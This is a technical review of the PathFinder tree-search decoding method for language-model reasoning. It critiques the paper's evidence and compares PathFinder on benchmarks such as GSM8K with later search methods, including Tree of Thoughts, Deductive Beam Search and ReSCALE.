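Golovneva and colleagues suggest that FLAN-T5-XL helped most on CSQA because it had trained on that task, while GSM8K is harder to evaluate and StrategyQA was unfamiliar to it. The explanation for CSQA is convincing, but the one for StrategyQA is doubtful, because FLAN-T5-XL scored 73.4% on that task by itself, well above LLaMA-7B's 61.1%. Longpre and colleagues also group StrategyQA with GSM8K and CSQA as chain-of-thought tests, and don't list it among the tasks they held out of training. A simpler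 explanation is that FLAN-T5-XL was poor at judging another model's reasoning, which is a different skill from answering questions.

The table has no row for text-davinci-003, the judge, answering the questions itself, so the results don't show whether the search added anything to what the judge could already do. Using a judge could still be practical if judging took much less compute than answering, but here the judge had to process every finished chain.

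### Claims without an experiment

The abstract also states that the model "generalizes well to longer, unseen reasoning chains". No experiment in the paper tests this, although comparing accuracy on short and long GSM8K problems could have. With the n-gram scorer, PathFinder gained 6.7 points over greedy decoding on CSQA but only 0.3 on GSM8K, where solutions are longer. This is limited evidence against the claim, but it doesn't refute it because the datasets differ in many other ways.

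The paper is also inconsistent about the number of tasks. The abstract mentions three, while the introduction, the conclusion and the main table's caption mention four. The table itself has three. An earlier draft may have included a fourth dataset, but the paper contains no results for one.

Besides the cost in computation, Golovneva and colleagues state one limitation themselves: they tested few models and few tasks.

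### The case for cheap scorers

Golovneva and colleagues prefer a good scoring function to a verifier because it would run faster and use less memory. For a pool of 22 chains, the n-gram scorer makes 231 comparisons of short word lists, which an ordinary processor does almost instantly, whereas a verifier has to process all 22 chains with a large model. The researchers acknowledge that text-davinci-003 was more accurate overall and describe the choice as a trade-off between accuracy and resources.

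Answer voting weakens the argument for the n-gram scorer. It takes less computation because it only counts final answers, and with 16 independent chains it scored higher than the n-gram version of PathFinder, by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 5.8 on StrategyQA.

Text similarity is more clearly useful when there is no short answer to count. Two correct programs or summaries are rarely identical, so voting fails without a way to recognise equivalent answers. Jain and colleagues raised accuracy on HumanEval from 43.5% with a random pick to 53.9% by counting shared words, without a second model or token probabilities. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) also argues against exact matching and looks for clusters of similar answers among their vectors. *A Self Consistency Based Reranking for Narrative Question Answering* (2026) still uses PathFinder's sum of similarities,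 but with sentence embeddings in place of trigrams. Golovneva and colleagues tested PathFinder's scorer on three datasets whose answers a program can match exactly, which is where it has the least advantage over a vote.

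## How PathFinder compares with other search methods

In 2023 and 2024, several other groups built tree searches with the same basic loop as PathFinder: sample some next steps, score them, keep a few and repeat. The methods differ mainly in how they score a step. PathFinder prunes by the probability that the generator gave to the step, which takes no extra computation, while the others use extra computation to judge whether the step is any good.

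### Tree of Thoughts

Yao, Yu and colleagues published the idea of tree search over reasoning steps in *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), seven months before PathFinder, although Golovneva and colleagues don't cite them. Each node in Yao and colleagues' tree is a partial solution, which consists of the question and all the steps so far. The model that writes the steps also rates each partial solution, or compares several and votes for the most promising.

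Their best-known test is the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). GPT-4 proposed possible next equations, then rated whether the numbers left over could still reach 24 (sure, maybe or impossible), and the program kept the five best partial solutions. This method solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games, compared with 4% for chain-of-thought prompting and 9% for a vote over 100 chains. At least one of the 100 chains was correct in only 49% of the games, so the tree search solved some games that none of the chains did. About 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts had failed after their first equation.

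The Game of 24 suits tree search unusually well. It's easy to see that 1, 2 and 3 are too small to make 24, but it's seldom this easy to see that a half-finished GSM8K solution will fail. GPT-4 also listed several next equations in one response, which helps to avoid duplicates. PathFinder samples each candidate separately, so it can easily generate the same step twice.

The ratings require extra calls to the model. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, avoid them by going back to a signal like PathFinder's. Their program always expands the partial solution with the lowest cost, where

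cost = depth / probability of the whole path

If the sampled tree contains a finished solution three steps deep with a path probability of 0.25, the search reaches some finished solution within 3/0.25 = 12 expansions, though that solution may be incorrect. With a fixed number of model calls, the search matched or beat the search orders from *Tree of Thoughts* on block stacking, logic questions and sorting. This somewhat supports PathFinder's signal, which takes little compute. But unlike PathFinder, this search uses the probability of the whole path and can return to a branch it left earlier.

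### Self-evaluation guided beam search

The method closest to PathFinder is the one from which it took its temperature schedule. Xie and colleagues also treat each step as a node and draw the survivors at random, with better odds for higher scores. Their score for a chain multiplies together, over all its steps,

P^λ × C^(1−λ)

P is the probability the model gave the step. C is the probability that the same model answers yes when asked whether the step is correct. With λ = 0.5, the two count equally. Because the product covers the whole chain, a doubtful early step keeps lowering the score in later rounds, which doesn't happen in PathFinder.

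Xie and colleagues tested the method mainly with Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote its GSM8K solutions as short Python programs. A single program was right 72.0% of the time, and a search that returned one program raised this to 80.2%. The search scored 74.5% with one of the two signals alone and 77.1% with the other. Each signal therefore helped somewhat on its own, including the probability that PathFinder relies on, but they worked better together.

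When both methods could vote over several programs, the search scored 85.5% and self-consistency 80.4%, but the search used 550,000 tokens per question and self-consistency used 7,400. A fairer test compared them at similar token use on Llama-2 13B, a mid-sized Meta model. The search scored 46.1% with 12,600 tokens, and self-consistency scored 41.8% with 13,900. On commonsense questions with matched token use, the search scored 0.4 points lower than self-consistency on both StrategyQA and CSQA.

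Xie and colleagues attribute this to the shorter solutions, which give errors less chance to accumulate. Consistent with this, their search with Codex gained 5.5 points on GSM8K problems with fewer than seven steps and 9.8 points on those with nine or more. PathFinder instead gained the most on CSQA, where solutions are short, which is a reason to doubt that this gain came from stopping errors early.

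Golovneva and colleagues ran Xie and colleagues' method on LLaMA-7B. To reduce the computation, they kept two chains and sampled four steps from each, but the run still took over four days. It scored 9.5% on GSM8K and 58.3% on StrategyQA, both below greedy decoding. This is weak evidence against the method, because Xie and colleagues sampled 16 steps per chain in their main experiments, and a vote between two chains can't settle a disagreement. Golovneva and colleagues also report the result only in a footnote, without saying whether the model wrote programs or plain text.

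A second rerun suggests that the small model was part of the problem. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Beam Search*, ran PathFinder on GSM8K with Llama-2 7B and got 21.8%, compared with 22.0% for greedy decoding. With the more capable ChatGPT, PathFinder scored 71.3% and greedy decoding 68.8%. Both reruns come from researchers promoting a competing method, but the explanation is plausible because a model that can't solve a problem is probably also poor at judging its own attempts.

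### RAP and Deductive Beam Search

RAP (Reasoning via Planning) is a 2023 method by Shibo Hao and colleagues. Golovneva and colleagues mention it as related work but don't compare results. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, that RAP uses the language model both to predict the state each action leads to and to score it.

RAP explores with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique known from programs that play Go. Each round starts at the top of the tree, follows promising branches to the edge, adds new steps there, estimates how well they turn out, and uses the result to update the average score of every step on the path. The score of a promising first step can therefore fall if its continuations go badly. In PathFinder, later steps don't change the score of an earlier one.

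Deductive Beam Search departs further from PathFinder by training a separate verifier for single steps. Zhu and colleagues automatically produced wrong steps from correct arithmetic solutions by changing a number, moving a later step forward or inserting a step from another problem. The verifier, a small classifier, learned to rank the original step above the wrong ones. In a second round of training, they added plausible mistakes written by Llama-2 7B. The verifier's training therefore included changed numbers, which PathFinder's contradiction test is likely to miss.

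The verifier was far from perfect, but it was good enough for a search that keeps five chains. When it ranked one correct GSM8K step against nine that Llama-2 7B had written, it put the correct one first 41% of the time and in the top five 86% of the time. Zhu and colleagues also found that the verifier's average score was 17% higher for right chains than for wrong ones, while the generating model's own average confidence was only 4% higher.

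| Method | Node | What guides the search | How it picks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathFinder | One step | Probability of the newest step, after two tests | Shared trigrams or a verifier |
| Tree of Thoughts | Partial solution | The model's own ratings or votes | Best-rated solution |
| Xie and colleagues | One step | Probability and self-rated correctness of all steps | Top chain or a vote |
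| RAP | State and action | The model's own scores, averaged over continuations | Best-scoring path |
| Deductive Beam Search | One step | Trained verifier, applied to all steps | Top chain or a vote |

### What the scores can and can't rank

The GSM8K scores below are percentages and date from 2023 and 2024. The last column shows the ratio of tokens used by the search to tokens used by self-consistency.

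| Method | Model | Single chain | Self-consistency | Search | Relative tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathFinder, n-gram scorer | LLaMA-7B | 11.0 | 15.3 | 11.3 | not given |
| PathFinder, text-davinci-003 verifier | LLaMA-7B | 11.0 | 15.3 | 15.4 | not given |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama-2 13B | not given | 41.8 | 46.1 | 0.9 |
| Xie and colleagues | Codex | 72.0 | 80.4 | 85.5 | 74 |
| Deductive Beam Search | Llama-2 7B | 22.0 | 28.1 | 31.2 | 2.0 |
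| Deductive Beam Search | Llama-2 70B | 41.7 | 64.8 | 58.3 | not given |

The methods can't be ranked by the search column, because their base models are so different. Deductive Beam Search scored twice as high as PathFinder's best version, but its base model also scored twice as high as PathFinder's without any search. Codex had a further advantage because a Python interpreter did its arithmetic.

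Comparing each search with self-consistency on the same model is safer, provided both use similar amounts of compute. Xie and colleagues' search compares favorably on Llama-2 13B. Zhu and colleagues' search does too, in a smaller experiment on Llama-2 7B, where they kept only one chain and sampled ten candidates for each step. Their search scored 29.3% and used about 30% fewer tokens than self-consistency. PathFinder has no comparable result. On this evidence, a tree search can be worth the compute on arithmetic when it includes a check on whether the steps are correct. It is unclear whether PathFinder's pruning, which uses less compute, is enough.

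The last row gives reason for caution with stronger models. When the verifier chose a single chain, Deductive Beam Search was 6.5 points behind self-consistency with Llama-2 70B and 5.4 points behind with ChatGPT. It came out ahead, at 67.6% and 83.5%, only when it added a vote over the final chains.

### Later evidence on diversity

Golovneva and colleagues concluded that a tree search needs diverse steps to beat generating whole chains of reasoning. Huang and colleagues found that most continuations from a shared point were near-duplicates, and that more similar continuations reached fewer different answers (a correlation of about −0.5). Answers were also more often right when the candidate steps differed more.

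They used this to save computation. Their program compares the candidate steps at each point, and if they are very similar, it keeps only the best two and samples fewer continuations from them. The largest saving was in Monte Carlo tree search with Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, a subset of MATH. Average token use fell by about 90%, from 134,000 to 14,000, while accuracy went from 88% to 89%. With beam search, which is closer to PathFinder, the program saved between 10% and 42% across their main experiments. If a search does about as well after dropping so many branches, those branches were contributing very little, as PathFinder's CSQA results also suggested.

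A search can also have diverse candidates but explore only a few of them. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (ICAPS 2026), Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on GSM8K, along with a second model that estimates how promising a partial solution is. A standard Monte Carlo tree search scored 56.7% with 6,000 to 8,000 tokens, but 53.6% with 16,000 to 18,000. The researchers examined the failures and found that the search had spent most of its effort on a few partial solutions it favoured early.

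Their replacement, ReSCALE, divides trials equally among the remaining candidates in each round, then drops the worse half. With eight candidates and 24 trials, for example, each candidate gets one trial in the first round, the best four get two more each, and the last two get another four each. ReSCALE also adds random noise to the initial ranking so that the same candidates don't always come first. At the largest budget, it scored 58.4% with the same two models. In a separate test, removing the halving procedure lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7. So generating different steps isn't enough if the selection rule then ignores most of them. The extra computation brought only a modest gain, however, since ReSCALE had already scored 55.1% at the smallest budget of at most 2,000 tokens.

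Huang and colleagues' experiments also show how much the models have improved. With beam search guided by the model's own confidence, Llama 3.1 8B scored about 89% on GSM8K and Qwen3-32B scored 98%. In 2023, LLaMA-7B, which is nearly the same size as Llama 3.1 8B, scored 11.0% with greedy decoding. The main results include no score for plain sampling, so we can't tell from them how much of the newer models' scores is due to search. At 98%, any search method has very little room to improve the score on this test.

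The confidence score in these experiments is the average log-probability of all the tokens in the chain so far, so it closely resembles PathFinder's pruning score. A process reward model did better with Llama 3.1 8B (91.3%) but not with Qwen3-32B (97.5%). The confidence score takes little compute and may be adequate when the model is strong and finds the problems easy, which was not the case for PathFinder.

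### Later evidence on imperfect scorers

PathFinder also found that having more finished chains to choose from eventually hurts results because the scorer makes mistakes. The same thing can happen at every round of pruning.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, ran step-level beam search with two 7-billion-parameter models and trained verifiers. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished chain. On GSM8K, search guided by a process reward model beat ordinary sampling by more than 20 points with one finished chain, but it was behind with 16 chains and trailed by about 5 points with 32. On the harder MATH problems, it trailed by 20 to 30 points with 32 chains.

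To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined searches guided by a verifier that estimates the chance of eventual success. They completed each partial solution several times to see which could still lead to the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the verifier had at some point discarded every branch that could have succeeded. Sampling more candidates for each kept chain didn't help, and sometimes reduced coverage. Golovneva and colleagues saw a similar result when they raised the branching factor on CSQA.

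Yu and colleagues matched the methods by the number of finished chains, not by tokens. This favoured the search, which generated eight candidates for every step it kept, and makes its worse result more striking. But coverage is useful only if something can pick out the right chain. Thirty-two independent chains may contain more correct answers than a tree and still lead to a worse final choice.

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, measured the accuracy of the final choice on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and a matching process reward model. The simplest method, which generated eight whole chains and returned the one whose ending the reward model scored highest, averaged 72.7%. The best beam search averaged 71.9%, and Monte Carlo tree search averaged 71.2%. These differences are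 not statistically significant, but the tree searches used considerably more tokens.

At least one of the eight chains was right 79.8% of the time, so the reward model often failed to select a correct chain that the generator had produced. The reward model was also less reliable earlier in a solution. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with whether the answer was right near the end, but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. A tree search has to use those less reliable scores to make its first cuts, while a method that scores only finished chains never uses them.

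Cinquin and colleagues tested only one pair of models, so a better reward model could change the result. But their finding supports pruning leniently at first, as PathFinder does, since early scores may be the least reliable.

### Where search does well

In their survey, Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search is most effective when a program can check the answer, either with a numerical checker in mathematics or by running tests in programming. They put the typical gains there at 10% to 40% over greedy decoding, a weak baseline, and describe the gains on open-ended writing as marginal. They warn that more search can lower accuracy if the scorer is only loosely related to correctness. They recommend a small self-consistency vote for easy or short problems, a description that fits CSQA.

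The Game of 24 is the clearest case, because anyone can check whether an expression equals 24. Ugadiarov and colleagues' ReSCALE scored 85.3% on it at the largest budget, compared with 54.1% for choosing the best of 32 whole attempts. On GSM8K, where checking an answer requires the answer key, ReSCALE led the best of 32 by only 5 points.

An exact check at the end can remove the problem of choosing among finished chains, which was serious for PathFinder, but it can't recover a correct branch that the search has already pruned. A checker can test each of 22 chains to find a right one, so extra wrong chains do no harm beyond the added computation.

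### Exploration inside the model

A search normally leaves the model unchanged, so what it finds on one question doesn't help with the next. Newer work uses search to produce training data instead. rStar-Math (2025), for example, finds good solutions with Monte Carlo tree search, trains the model and its scorer on them, then repeats the process with the improved pair. This takes a lot of computation, but developers do it during training and don't have to repeat it for every question.

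Reinforcement learning can teach a model to explore without an explicit tree. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model, learned this from rewards for correct answers. Such models write one long chain of reasoning in which they try an approach, check it, and go back if it fails. This can be wasteful because, according to the survey, strong models often overthink simple questions.

PathFinder would need changes to work with a model that writes long, exploratory chains of reasoning. It treats each sentence as a small step towards the answer, but in these chains a sentence may be a guess that the model is about to reject.
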